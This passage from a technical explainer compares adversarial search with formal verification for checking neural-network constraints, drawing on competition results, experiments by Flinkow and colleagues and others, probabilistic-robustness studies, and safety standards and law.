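The search finds a counterexample in a corner of the square after two steps. If it had started at the data point, it would not have moved, because both relu functions receive exactly 0 there and common software sets their slope at 0 to 0, which makes the gradient zero. A random start avoids this. Restarts also help when a search gets stuck at a local minimum where the margin is still positive.

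Ordinary PGD also depends heavily on well-chosen settings, such as the step size, so Flinkow and colleagues used AutoPGD, a version that adjusts its own steps, in their 2026 experiments.

Fischer and colleagues take the limit on distance, which keeps the search inside the neighbourhood, out of the formula and enforce it by projection. They advise against leaving it in the formula because the loss would then add a distance to a difference between scores. The two have different magnitudes, so the search tends to reduce one and neglect the other.

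### When the search has no direction

Attacks on classifiers usually raise the training loss −log p, which has a nonzero gradient even when the model is right. A constraint loss may have zero gradient when the constraint holds. In the example, DL2's loss for y ≤ 0.15 is max(0, y − 0.15), which is zero at the starting point (0.03, −0.01) and at every input close by. A search that follows the gradient to raise this loss therefore never leaves the starting point. If the model obeys the constraint at most of its data points, most searches will start where the gradient is zero.

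Fischer and colleagues avoid the problem by minimising the loss of the negated constraint. The negation of y ≤ 0.15 is y > 0.15, whose loss at the starting point is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. This loss falls as y rises, so minimising it moves the search towards a violation. With DL2, the search encounters a flat loss only if the evaluator maximises the loss of the original constraint instead.

A signed margin also solves the problem, because its value still varies within the region where the constraint holds. For a ≤ b the margin is b − a. For "and" it is the smaller of the two parts' margins, and for "or" it is the larger. However, the smaller of two margins depends on only one part of the formula at a time. That is acceptable in a search, but in training it means that the other part has no influence.

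Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow and colleagues introduced in 2026, smooths the minimum and maximum. It counts violations as positive. If A and B are the signed violations of two parts, the value of "A and B" is

(1/p) · ln(e^(pA) + e^(pB))

As p grows, this approaches the larger of A and B. Suppose p is 5 and the two parts hold by margins of 0.1 and 0.5, so A = −0.1 and B = −0.5. The value is about −0.07, and the part closer to failing has 88% of the influence on the gradient. If both parts hold by 0.1 instead, the value is about +0.04, which looks like a violation although there is none. An evaluator therefore has to check the original constraint at the input the search returns.

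Fuzzy logics give each statement a truth value from 0 to 1. Once a comparison holds, its value is 1 and, as with DL2, its gradient is zero. In some fuzzy logics, the gradient can also be zero where a rule fails. In Łukasiewicz logic, "A and B" has the value max(0, A + B − 1), so truth values of 0.4 and 0.5 give zero, and a small increase in either still gives zero.

### Proving that no neighbour fails

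Now suppose the constraint on the same small network is y ≤ 0.3. A search would find no violation, because y is the absolute difference between x₁ and x₂ and never exceeds 0.2 in this neighbourhood. A verifier has to prove that no violation exists without trying every input.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Both inputs lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Each relu therefore lies between 0 and 0.2, and their sum lies between 0 and 0.4. The proof fails because the upper bound of 0.4 exceeds the limit of 0.3.

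No input produces 0.4. That would require x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both to equal 0.2, but one is the negative of the other. Interval bounds lose this connection. Splitting into cases restores it:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then relu(x₂ − x₁) is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2.
- If x₁ < x₂, then relu(x₁ − x₂) is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 0.2.

Every neighbour belongs to one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 0.2 and the constraint holds throughout the neighbourhood.

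Marabou, the verifier that Casadio et al. and Flinkow et al. used, combines linear programming with a solver for logical formulas. It searches for an input that breaks the constraint, here one for which y > 0.3. Once it has fixed which relu functions are active, the remaining conditions are linear, and a linear program can either find an input that satisfies them or show that none exists. In the example, no input satisfies them in either case. Any input that did would be a counterexample.

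The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces the intervals with linear bounds, which keep track of how quantities depend on the inputs. For t between −0.2 and 0.2, relu(t) never exceeds 0.5t + 0.1. Applying this to both parts gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2

The inputs cancel out, and the proof succeeds without any splitting. Any line s·t with a slope s between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for relu(t), but some slopes work much better than others. Using slope 1 for one relu and 0 for the other proves only that y ≥ −0.2, while using equal slopes proves that y ≥ 0, which is exact. The α in the name refers to adjusting these slopes by gradient steps, and the β refers to including the conditions of a split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, in the bounds.

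Linear bounds alone are usually too loose for larger networks, so the verifier uses branch and bound, splitting only the cases in which the bounds fail. If k ReLU functions can be either active or inactive within the neighbourhood, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, more than a billion for k = 30. More of these functions can switch as the radius ε grows, so proofs generally become harder.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

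A verifier returns "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". It may return "unknown" because it ran out of time or because its bounds are too loose. A verifier is sound if its proofs are always right, and complete if it would always reach a decision given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier PyRAT as both sound and complete for networks built from relu functions.

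Anyone can check a refutation by running the model on the counterexample. A proof is harder to check, and verifiers are programs that can contain bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The networks were trained to make these hard for ordinary searches to find. If a verifier claims to prove robustness in a neighbourhood that contains one of the counterexamples, it must be wrong.

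*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) included 60 cases of this kind. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that uses PGD and bounds without splitting, found no counterexample in any of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 but also gave one incorrect result. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave eight incorrect results.

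The competition can't detect every false proof. When tools disagree, a verdict of "proved" stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases involving two small image transformers, whereas α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the test's designers had removed images for which a strong search could find counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining cases may not expose unsound verifiers. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that another program can check.

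### Rounding errors

Computers store most fractions only approximately, and this affects both proofs and counterexamples. In the small example, we could instead split the neighbourhood at x₁ = 0. In each half, interval bounds give a maximum of 0.1 for one relu and 0.2 for the other, which is just enough to prove y ≤ 0.3. But in standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, slightly more than the stored value of 0.3, so a program would fail to complete the proof. This error is harmless, but if rounding made a bound too low, the verifier could report an invalid proof.

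The program that runs the model also rounds, so a proof about exact real numbers may not cover it, and the same network can give slightly different outputs on different software. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to break the limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a constraint while another supplied an accepted counterexample to it.

Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed program. A counterexample that violates the output condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the fixed program rounds too. An evaluator can reduce the risk from rounding by running each counterexample on the deployed model and by proving a slightly stricter constraint than required,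 such as y ≤ 0.299 instead of y ≤ 0.3.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

The networks in the 2026 competition had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table gives its results for six groups of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for chatbot questions | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
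| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has nearly two thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every case for it and left more than a third of the transformer cases unsettled. Some of the VGG16 cases let only a single pixel change, so few relu functions can switch. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than relu, and their cases let every colour value in the image change by up to 1/255.

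Verifiers have clearly improved on the smaller networks. Early ones took from seconds to days on each ACAS Xu case and never finished some. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case. The chatbot filters come from the research on robot and medical questions described earlier. Two tools settled each of their boxes within 20 seconds.

Finding a violation is often much easier than proving there is none. In the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Part of both gaps arises because SuperSimple returned results for fewer groups of networks than α,β-CROWN.

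Even networks trained to make proofs easier can be too hard to verify. For one such network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, α,β-CROWN could not decide 14% of 10,000 cases at a radius of 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case.

### Search and proof on the same networks

In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues applied both methods to the same small networks. They trained each network with a penalty from one logic: QLL, DL2, one of four fuzzy logics, or STL, a signed logic that other researchers had developed for behaviour over time. During training, they searched the neighbourhood of each training image for the input with the highest penalty, then adjusted the network to lower the penalty there. They ran every experiment with five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training.

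For the greyscale images, the test search took 20 steps and had two restarts. As described earlier, it was run both with each network's own loss and with a single loss for all networks, in this case QLL's. Marabou had 30 seconds per case and, judging by the percentages, seems to have checked about 100 images per run. Verification took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training.

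Strong classification robustness is the clearest test of the flat loss because the constraint is a single comparison, so the logics can't differ in how they treat "and" or "or". DL2's loss is the same as QLL's except that it is zero wherever the constraint holds. The table shows the percentage of images that passed each test.

| Images and radius | Training penalty | Search, own loss | Search, QLL loss | Proved | Unknown |
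|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| Digits, 0.1 | QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Clothing, 0.2 | DL2 | 100.0 | 39.4 | 15.2 | 17.8 |
| Clothing, 0.2 | QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 |

The search found practically no counterexamples for the DL2 networks when it used DL2's own loss, but with the QLL loss it found them near 37% of the digits and 61% of the clothing images. The networks, the images and the constraint were the same, so the difference comes from the loss that guided the search.

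The flat loss probably also harmed training. In their training formula, Flinkow and colleagues maximise the penalty of the constraint itself, whereas Fischer and colleagues minimise the loss of its negation. If the software follows the formula, the DL2 networks often trained on neighbours that violated the constraint no more than random ones would. The comparison may therefore underrate DL2 as its inventors designed it.

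Classification robustness is a conjunction of comparisons, one for each wrong class. The next table gives the results for handwritten digits at ε = 0.2, with the share of random neighbours that satisfied the constraint (CAcc) for comparison.

| Training penalty | Random neighbours | Search, own loss | Search, QLL loss | Proved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
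| Łukasiewicz (fuzzy) | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product (fuzzy) | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager (fuzzy) | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| STL | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The networks trained with fuzzy logics passed their own search for violations at 92% to 95% of the data points, but Marabou proved the constraint at none. The QLL networks passed at only 67.7%, but Marabou proved the constraint at some points. An evaluator who reported only the pass rate, called constraint security (CSec), would have called the fuzzy-logic networks robust and ranked them above the QLL networks.

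A CSec figure can be close to the truth or far from it, depending on the loss that guides the search. When the same search used the QLL loss, the fuzzy networks passed at only 0.2% to 0.3% of the points, almost exactly what the verifier found. Flinkow and colleagues write that the gap between CSec and proof is consistently smaller for networks trained with QLL. For this constraint, that is true only if the search tests each network using the loss it was trained with, because the fuzzy networks have the smallest gap when the search uses the QLL loss for every network.

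An evaluator with no verifier could still have suspected a weak search by comparing its score (CSec) with the score for random neighbours (CAcc). The fuzzy networks' own searches scored at most 2.3 percentage points below random draws, so they were hardly better than guessing. Such a small gap doesn't prove that a search is weak, because a network may really have few violations, but it is a good reason to repeat the search with another loss. A data point should then pass only if no search finds a violation near it.

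A search guided by a signed loss can still miss violations. STL's loss isn't flat where the constraint holds, yet when the STL networks were searched with it, no violation was found at 68.5% of the points. A search with QLL's loss left only 8.2% of the points without a violation. Flinkow and colleagues show that the gradient of STL's "and" can point in a quite different direction from that of the true maximum, which may explain why the STL search misses violations.

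For the QLL networks, the verifier proved 46% of the neighbourhoods free of violations and left 30% undecided, so the true share lies between 46% and 76%. The search lowers the upper limit to about 68%, with some uncertainty because it covered the whole test set and the verifier only a sample. At half the radius, ε = 0.1, Marabou proved 88.2% of the QLL cases and left only 0.8% undecided, but it still proved none for the fuzzy networks.

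The results vary greatly between seeds. For QLL, the average is 46.0% and the standard deviation is 23.2 percentage points, so even the average of five runs is uncertain by about 10 points. For DL2, the average is 10.4% and the standard deviation is 21.6 points. Five runs can produce these two numbers only if one run reached about 49% and the other four averaged less than 1%. Training with DL2 can therefore occasionally do as well as a typical run with QLL, and studies with a single seed could have reached very different conclusions about it.

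Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL led to substantially more proofs than every other logic on every constraint they tested. Their figures support this for classification robustness and for the clothing and footwear rule, but STL did exactly as well as QLL on strong classification robustness. On the two dice rules, QLL and STL differ by less than the variation between seeds, and the test set has only 68 photographs.

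The networks were also very small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels, because larger ones would have taken too long to verify. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative. They chose Marabou because it accepts more kinds of constraint than some other verifiers. Marabou was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, so the results don't show whether a faster verifier would have settled the 30% of cases Marabou left undecided.

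## Whether rare violations matter

In the earlier example of a model that adds up 784 pixel values, one image had a violation halfway to the edge of its neighbourhood, but the chance of hitting a violation with random noise was below e⁻³²⁰. A verifier would fail this image even though any practical amount of random testing would pass it, and evaluators disagree about which verdict should count.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) require a model to withstand most changes to an input instead of all of them. Zhao also prefers to judge a model by how often random changes cause violations, as do Webb and colleagues. Between them, these researchers argue that most disturbances arise by chance, that few useful models are free of violations, that engineers already accept small failure rates elsewhere, and that requiring robustness in the worst case makes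 models less accurate.

### Disturbances that nobody chose

Zhao considers worst-case tests often unnecessary for models that work in benign surroundings, where no adversary chooses disturbances such as the noise in a camera sensor or the vibration of its mount. Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit a model that faces an effective adversary, and that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more in that case.

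Even without an adversary, a violation rate depends on the distribution of disturbances, which evaluators rarely know. They often use uniform noise because it is convenient, but real noise may be stronger in the dark parts of a picture, and motion blur depends on how fast things move. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* therefore uses the learned, unfavourable noise mentioned earlier. For two networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, the table shows the percentage of neighbours that keep the correct class at a radius of 16/255. It counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

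| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack, a set of strong searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.21 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50 | 94.94 | 92.42 | 86.84 | 0.00 |

An engineer who tested with uniform noise would choose ResNet18, but ResNet50 copes much better with the learned noise.

The learned distribution isn't the worst possible one. In another run, noise that depended only on the image's label lowered the figure for ResNet18 to 64.88%. If every distribution is allowed, the worst one puts all its probability on a single counterexample, and the measure becomes the worst-case measure again. The evaluator therefore has to decide which distributions are plausible, preferably from measurements made where the model will be used.

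An attacker ignores the distribution. If one in a million random changes causes a violation, someone who tries a million of them has a 63% chance of finding one. A search that follows the gradient may need only a few steps.

Optimising with the model can do the same damage even when nobody intends harm. Suppose an engineer uses a model to predict the strength of 10 million designs for a machine part, and the model hugely overestimates one design in a million but is right about the rest. About ten designs then have absurdly high predictions. The engineer picks the design with the highest prediction, which is almost certainly one of those ten.

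### How often zero is attainable

Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. They think training such a network to be perfectly robust is almost certainly infeasible, and they doubt that anyone could prove it robust even if it were. A test that accepts only zero violations would fail every candidate, so the manufacturer could not use it to tell which network is safer.

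This argument is strong for large image classifiers but weaker for simple rules. For example, the linear models that Goyal and colleagues trained with a solver obey the loan rule throughout the recorded ranges, with almost no loss of accuracy on test records that follow the rule. A lender who can use such a model has little reason to accept even one forbidden approval in a million.

### Tolerable failure rates

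Safety engineers work with failure rates, as Zhao points out. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four levels. At the strictest, a safety function that acts on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A function that acts continuously may fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours.

These targets can be very hard to meet for a model that makes many predictions. A network that classifies ten camera images a second makes 36,000 predictions an hour. If every violation caused a dangerous failure, the network would need a violation rate below about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per prediction to meet the hourly limit.

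Not every violation does harm. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups, fail-safes and human supervision, so a safe system can contain a model with a much higher violation rate. The backups help less if they fail on the same inputs, as a second camera might if it feeds the same network. The targets in IEC 61508 also don't transfer directly to software. A design fault in software recurs whenever the same conditions do, so the standard mainly prescribes development and testing techniques.

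A small rate can also produce many violations when a model has many users. With a violation rate of one in a million and a billion queries a day,

10⁹ queries × 10⁻⁶ violations per query = 1,000 violations a day

To bring this down to one violation a year, the rate would have to be about 2.7 × 10⁻¹². An evaluator would need about 1.1 × 10¹² random draws without a violation to show such a rate with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule given earlier. Users take three years to run the model that many times. The calculation also assumes that users' queries follow the same distribution as the evaluator's draws.

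Whether 1,000 violations a day are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. A thousand mislabelled holiday photographs hardly matter, but a thousand wrong doses of a drug could kill people. Suppose one model violates its constraint once in 1,000 uses, at a cost of 100 dollars each time, and another once in a million uses, at a cost of 10 million dollars each time. The first costs an average of 10 cents per use and the second 10 dollars, so comparing only their violation rates would favour the model that costs a hundred times as much. An evaluator can avoid this by grouping violations by severity and setting stricter limits for the more severe ones. Average cost is also a poor guide if a single violation could ruin the company or cause irreversible harm.

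### What the worst case costs in accuracy

Robey and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with a simple model. The inputs of two classes follow normal distributions with different centres, the classifier is linear, and the neighbourhood is a Euclidean ball of radius ε around a data point. To classify the whole ball correctly, the classifier must keep its decision boundary at least ε from the data point. If it may misclassify a fraction ρ of the ball's volume, the boundary can cut off a cap containing that fraction.

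With many features, even a cap with a very small share of the volume can start close to the centre, because random changes mostly run parallel to the boundary. For 784 features, a tolerance of 1% reduces the required distance from ε to about 0.08ε, and a tolerance of one in a million reduces it to about 0.17ε. Robey and colleagues prove that, for any fixed tolerance above zero, the extra error compared with the most accurate classifier possible shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of features d grows, but it doesn't shrink when the tolerance is zero.

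Tolerating rare violations reduces protection against an attacker. By the same figures, if a data point is 0.17ε from the boundary, only one random neighbour in a million is on the wrong side, but an attacker who knows the direction can reach the boundary by moving the point a sixth of the permitted distance.

The theory probably overstates the conflict between accuracy and robustness for real images. Two normal distributions overlap, so some inputs of one class lie within ε of inputs from the other, and no classifier can be right throughout both neighbourhoods. The image sets that Yang and colleagues measured don't overlap this way at the usual radii, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for them, even if current training methods don't find it.

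The loss of accuracy also varies between tasks. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, training against worst cases found by projected gradient descent (PGD) lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.38% to 84.38%. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.37% to 99.16%, and the network still classified 94.45% of the digits correctly under attack.

### Training on the worst few per cent

Robey and colleagues' own method aims between the average neighbour and the worst one. They would like to minimise a quantile of the loss, which ignores the worst share ρ of the neighbours. Because this is hard to optimise, they instead minimise the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) for that share, which is never smaller than the quantile. It has the formula

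CVaR = minimum over α of: α + (1/ρ) · average of max(0, loss − α)

The method draws random neighbours of each training image and adjusts α in a few steps until roughly a fraction ρ of the neighbours' losses exceed α. It then changes the network's parameters to reduce the excess. With 20 neighbours and ρ = 0.1, it lowers the average of the two highest losses. If ρ is 1, it trains on the average loss over all the neighbours, and if ρ is close to 0, it trains on the highest loss drawn.

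The highest loss among 20 random neighbours is far below the worst-case loss. In the pixel-sum example, the largest of 20 random changes is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the worst change is 48 standard deviations above it.

Robey and colleagues tested their networks by drawing 100 neighbours of each test image and counting the images with a violation rate of at most ρ. The table gives their results, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

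| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images with a violation rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| Worst case (PGD) | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

The CVaR network lost about half a percentage point of accuracy and had the most images with a low violation rate. But the attack made it misclassify nearly every image, as it did with the ordinary network.

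### PRBench

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, made the first broad comparison of training methods by both worst-case robustness and violation rate. They tested 229 models, covering 13 training methods, ten network designs and seven image datasets. For worst-case robustness, they measured accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack and another search. For the violation rate, they drew 100 random neighbours of each test image and reported the average share of neighbours classified correctly, along with the share of images whose violation rate was below a limit.

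The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again at a radius of 8/255. AT-PR is a hybrid method that runs several attacks on each image and trains on the counterexample surrounded by the largest region of errors. The last two columns give the share of images with a violation rate of at most 1%. The first is the published figure, which covers only correctly classified images. The second is approximate and is the published figure multiplied by accuracy.

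| Training | Accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Random neighbours correct | At most 1%, correct images | At most 1%, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 98.24 | 84.8 |
| Worst case (PGD) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 98.01 | 82.2 |

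By the published measures, training against worst cases also gives better violation rates than training with noise or CVaR. A geometric explanation is that it pushes the nearest violation further from the data point, where random changes rarely reach it. Training for the rate only has to move violations out of the reach of random changes, so a search may still find them. However, training for the rate keeps more accuracy, and noise training is about ten times as fast as PGD training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve the rate.

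This suggestion depends partly on which images they count. They count a misclassified image as a failure under attack but leave it out of the figures for random noise, so a less accurate network is tested against noise on an easier selection of images. They argue that being consistently wrong isn't robustness, and quote another study's view that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. But a score of zero would include the image in the average and lower the result.

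When all the images count, the order changes. Noise training ranks first at 89.4%, and PGD training falls below even ordinary training. For someone who wants correct answers under mild random noise, PGD training's lower violation rate doesn't make up for its lower accuracy.

Stronger noise favours worst-case training. At a radius of 0.12, nearly four times as large, multiplying accuracy by the share of correct neighbours gives about 80% for PGD training, 66% for noise training and 45% for ordinary training. However, the largest network, a pre-trained image transformer with 307 million parameters, did slightly better with ordinary training (87%) than with PGD training (86%) even at this radius. Whether worst-case training also gives a better rate therefore depends on the network and the radius.

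Worst-case training also gives some protection when the noise distribution is unknown. At a radius of 0.12, the ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise kept the correct class for 70.48% of neighbours under uniform noise but only 49.32% under Gaussian noise. For the PGD-trained network, the figures were 94.85% and 91.54%.

The two studies' results for CVaR conflict. Robey and colleagues found that it gave far lower violation rates than noise training, whereas in PRBench's results for ResNet-18, noise training gave higher accuracy and lower violation rates than CVaR. The networks and training settings differed, so it isn't clear that CVaR's focus on the worst few per cent of random neighbours is worth the extra computation.

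None of these results concerns violations as rare as one in a million. Even the hybrid method's network misclassified 0.32% of the random neighbours of images it had classified correctly, which would mean 3.2 million errors in a billion such queries. 100 draws around an image are too few to distinguish a violation rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

### A newer method with the same trade-off

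In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) alter each training image with a search that includes random noise, then give slightly less weight to images with very high losses. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 was about as accurate as one trained with PGD (82.44% against 82.00%). It kept the correct class more often under strong random noise (80.62% against 77.03%) but much less often under a PGD attack (32.53% against 45.80%). So a model can violate the constraint less often under random noise and still be less resistant to attack, even when accuracy hardly differs.

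Giving extreme losses less weight, which the researchers call essential, explains little of this gain. Without this reduced weighting, the network still kept the correct class for 79.81% of the noisy images. Removing it from the same network design made practically no difference on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes.

Their theory also points to a simpler method. When a classifier gets a neighbour wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss −log p is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A non-negative quantity can't reach 0.69 more often than its average divided by 0.69, which gives

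violation rate ≤ (average loss over random neighbours) / 0.69

The published bound uses more elaborate terms but reduces to this argument. Training on random noise lowers the same average directly. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir compare their method with several kinds of worst-case training but not with plain noise training, so their results don't show whether their more complicated method is needed.

### What standards and the law require

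ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, covers both approaches. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays stable over a region of inputs. Neither part specifies a maximum violation rate or how large the region must be for a given application.

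Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk AI systems, including most that assess a person's creditworthiness, such as the loan models discussed earlier. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and separately to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples. A lender who tests only with random noise has therefore addressed only part of the article.

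Article 15 doesn't name a threshold either. It requires providers to declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and calls for the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider who reports a violation rate or a proof under Article 15 has to justify the choice of radius, noise distribution and acceptable number of violations.

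## How constraint evaluation differs from accuracy

Prediction accuracy and CSat are both averages over the data points. Accuracy compares one output per data point with a label, whereas CSat counts a data point only if its whole neighbourhood is free of violations. CSat needs labels only if the constraint refers to them, as classification robustness does. A lender can therefore check the loan rule around applicants whose cases are still undecided.

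A model can have high accuracy and low constraint satisfaction, or the reverse. In the earlier example, the four invented applicants without a credit history have incomes of 2,900, 4,100, 4,600 and 5,600 dollars, and each income may vary by 300 dollars. The lender approved only the applicant earning 5,600 dollars, and the rule forbids approval below 5,000 dollars.

| Model | Correct decisions | Neighbourhoods without a violation |
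|---|---|---|
| Approves above 5,200 dollars | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Approves above 4,800 dollars | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Refuses everyone | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Approves everyone | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The model that refuses everyone looks fairly accurate only because this lender refused most of the four applicants. If a lender had approved 70% of its applicants, the same model would be correct for 30% of them and still never break the rule.

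### What a sample and an average can miss

Accuracy is easy to estimate. An estimate from 1,000 randomly chosen test records will be within about three percentage points of the true accuracy 95% of the time. A constraint that must hold for every possible input is harder to check, because it may fail only on inputs so rare that the sample contains none of them.

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) gives a simple example. An engineer must choose a number θ as close to 1 as possible, but no larger than any value x that can occur. If x can come arbitrarily close to 0, the right choice is 0. An engineer who knows only the recorded values will choose the smallest. When the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest of 1,000 is about 0.001, which is nearly right. But if the share of values below x is about e^(−1/x) for small x, the smallest of 1,000 is around 0.14, and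 with a million records it is still about 0.07.

Averaging the size of the violations causes a different problem. Suppose a model predicts that half the households will spend 500 dollars less than their income in total, but 10 dollars over the limit on going out. It predicts that the other half will spend 100 dollars more than their income, but 50 dollars below the limit on going out. On average, total spending is 200 dollars below income and spending on going out is 20 dollars below the limit, so the averages satisfy both rules even though every household breaks one. Boero and colleagues warn of this case and propose training models under a limit that applies to each data point separately.

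One test of the idea used a classifier that predicts whether a team of language-model agents will solve a programming task. Most of the training tasks came from the MBPP collection, and far fewer came from HumanEval. Ordinary training, which minimised the average loss, did worse on the HumanEval tasks. A version of the new method that relaxes the limit for a few difficult examples raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% relative to ordinary training. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1% but accuracy fell by only 0.7%, mainly because the classifier became less confident about answers it still got right.

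A model can meet a limit on the loss for an example and still answer it incorrectly. With the stricter version of the method, nearly every test example had a loss below 1.5, which means only that the correct answer received a probability above e^(−1.5), or about 22%, so a wrong answer could have received a higher one. The limit applied to the examples themselves, not to their neighbourhoods.

### The DeepSaDe experiment

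The best evidence on how far accuracy and constraint satisfaction can diverge comes from *DeepSaDe*, in which Goyal and colleagues measured both on the same networks. They used the rules described earlier for household expenses (41,417 households), loans (492 applications) and Beatles songs (793 songs). Each network had three small hidden layers. They trained some networks with a penalty for broken rules, choosing the smallest penalty weight that gave the fewest violations on a separate validation set.

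Their own method, also called DeepSaDe, guarantees that the network obeys the rule throughout the recorded ranges. It repeats these steps:

1. Compute interval bounds on the values that can reach the last layer, and copy the features that the rule mentions, such as income, directly to that layer.
2. Find weights for the last layer that satisfy the rule for every combination of values within those bounds. The method first tries a few points along the usual gradient step. If none works, the solver Z3 searches nearby for weights that also fit as many labels as possible.
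3. If the resulting network is the best so far on the validation set, save it.
4. Adjust the earlier layers by gradient descent. This can break the guarantee, so return to step 1.

The verifier Marabou then searched for a counterexample within a scaled distance of 0.1 of each data point. The results are averages over five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. For expenses, the fifth column gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

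| Task | Training | Rule holds at data points (%) | AdI | Accuracy (%) or error | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | Penalty | 93.50 | 0.97 | error 30.50 | 227 |
| Expenses | DeepSaDe | 100 | 0 | error 38.36 | 102,341 |
| Loans | Ordinary penalty | 100 | 0.002 | 80.04 | 45 |
| Loans | Semantic loss | 100 | 0.002 | 80.17 | 45 |
| Loans | DeepSaDe | 100 | 0 | 80.04 | 447 |
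| Songs | Ordinary penalty | 99.97 | 0.29 | 76.51 | 196 |
| Songs | Semantic loss | 99.97 | 0.42 | 82.53 | 101 |
| Songs | DeepSaDe | 100 | 0 | 80.11 | 6,580 |

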